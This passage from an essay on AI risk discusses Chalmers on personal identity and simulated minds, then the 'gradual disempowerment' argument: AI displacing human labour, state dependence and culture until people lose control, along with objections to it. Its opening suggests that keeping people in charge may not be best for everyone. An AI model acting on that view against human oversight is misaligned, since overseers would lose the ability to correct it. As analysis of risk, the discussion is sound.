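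An impartial judge would also have to consider what people might do to the machines, so keeping people in charge is not necessarily the best outcome for everyone affected. Chalmers says that if the inhabitants of a simulated world were conscious, switching it off "would be a form of genocide".

Chalmers says that Prinz, in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, appears to hold a version of the view that people's special concern for their own futures is irrational, or at best has no rational basis. As Chalmers explains the view, there are facts about whether a future person has my body or my memories, but there may be no further fact that makes that person *me*. Without such a fact, he thinks, it is difficult to justify caring about one future person in a way I don't care about others. He leans towards this conclusion if there are no such further facts, though he finds the concern itself impossible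 to give up.

If remaining the same person does not matter in itself, the possibility that an upload would be a different person is no objection to uploading. Extinction would still be harmful, because people would still have reasons to care about their unfinished projects and about one another, and the suffering of someone who starves is bad whoever that person is.

### Losing control without an explosion

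Vinge expected "true technological unemployment" as the singularity approached, with productive work limited to an ever smaller elite. He also passed on a remark by the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler that governments with such powerful technology might decide they no longer needed citizens. Vinge treated these concerns as symptoms and side remarks, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) builds a whole argument on similar fears, one that does not depend on an intelligence explosion.

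Their argument starts with why economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy. Another is that these systems cannot run without people. Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages on things they want. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century. Nobody designed this dependence as a safeguard, and it is easy to overlook because people have never lived without it.

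AI would weaken employers' dependence on human workers by doing the work better or more cheaply. Companies that insisted on human decisions would lose business to competitors that let AI decide. A human expert takes years to train, whereas a company can copy a trained AI for the price of the computing. Employers must also pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for machines. Young people might stop preparing for careers they expected AI to take over, which would leave employers with fewer qualified people to hire.

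The same thing could happen outside the economy. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to give its citizens a say. If AI also produced much of people's culture and even companionship, the state could use it to influence what they thought, and people would find it harder to organize. Voters might try to protect human jobs by law, but companies that gained from replacing workers could spend their profits on changing the law and public opinion.

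People might not feel poor while this was happening. Suppose the economy grows from 100 to 1,000 while workers' share of it falls from 60% to 10%. Their income rises from 60 to 100, so they are two-thirds richer, but their share of the spending that guides the economy is a sixth of what it was. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment. It becomes *absolute* if machines also bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs. If necessities triple in price, the workers' 100 buys little more than half as much of them as their 60 did before. At the extreme, people can no longer afford to live and humanity goes extinct.

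Humans could gradually lose control without any machine seeking power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and traces it to many agents, with no single defining event. It concludes that managing the risk would in large part mean guiding how AI enters society and making sure that people's needs are met.

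In *Why do we need social singularity*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that societies do not slide towards disaster so passively. Jedlička points out that the feedback loops in such scenarios all make matters worse. People also react to what they expect. If enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they will withdraw their money and it will fail. Similarly, people who expected AI to make them powerless might start a major political conflict long before it could. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity".

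This shows that gradual disempowerment is not inevitable, although defenders of the idea write as if resistance would usually lose. They ask whether people would notice and stop the process, but they show only how resistance could fail. Conflict might not help people, however, because a government that feared a rival might respond by handing more of its decisions to machines. Jedlička concludes that many more futures are possible than these scenarios allow, and that some of them are worse.

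People could also keep their influence by owning the machines, just as pensioners live on investments without working. Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership or redistribution might keep people prosperous, but still expect AI to make more and more of the decisions. Owners also depend on the state to protect their property. Norway offers some reason for optimism because it earns a great deal from oil and still answers to its voters. But it was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs Norwegians to run the country.

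Perhaps the best hope is that loyal AI systems would help their users keep control. Kulveit and colleagues argue that loyalty is not enough. A company's loyal AI will help it cut its wage bill, even if everyone at the company would prefer a world in which no company did so. The two rivals who would both have been better off pausing faced the same problem. Still, AI that could explain the trap to millions of people and help them negotiate a way out would be a considerable advantage, so the outcome is less certain than the paper suggests.

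The claim that the loss would be effectively irreversible also depends on timing. In the past, rulers who failed to meet people's basic needs risked the collapse of systems that depended on them. People would still have this leverage while AI had replaced only some of them, but would lose it as AI replaced the rest.

The argument requires AI that can do most human work at a lower cost, competition that rewards its use, and a public reaction that is too late or too weak. It does not require machines that are more intelligent than the smartest human or have aims of their own. So people could lose control even if diminishing returns prevent an intelligence explosion, as Thorstad expects. Each company might be able to switch off its own AI, but might go bankrupt if it did so alone. A joint decision might have to go through institutions that AI already ran. A slow process would give people years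 to respond, but there might be no single moment when the need to respond became obvious.
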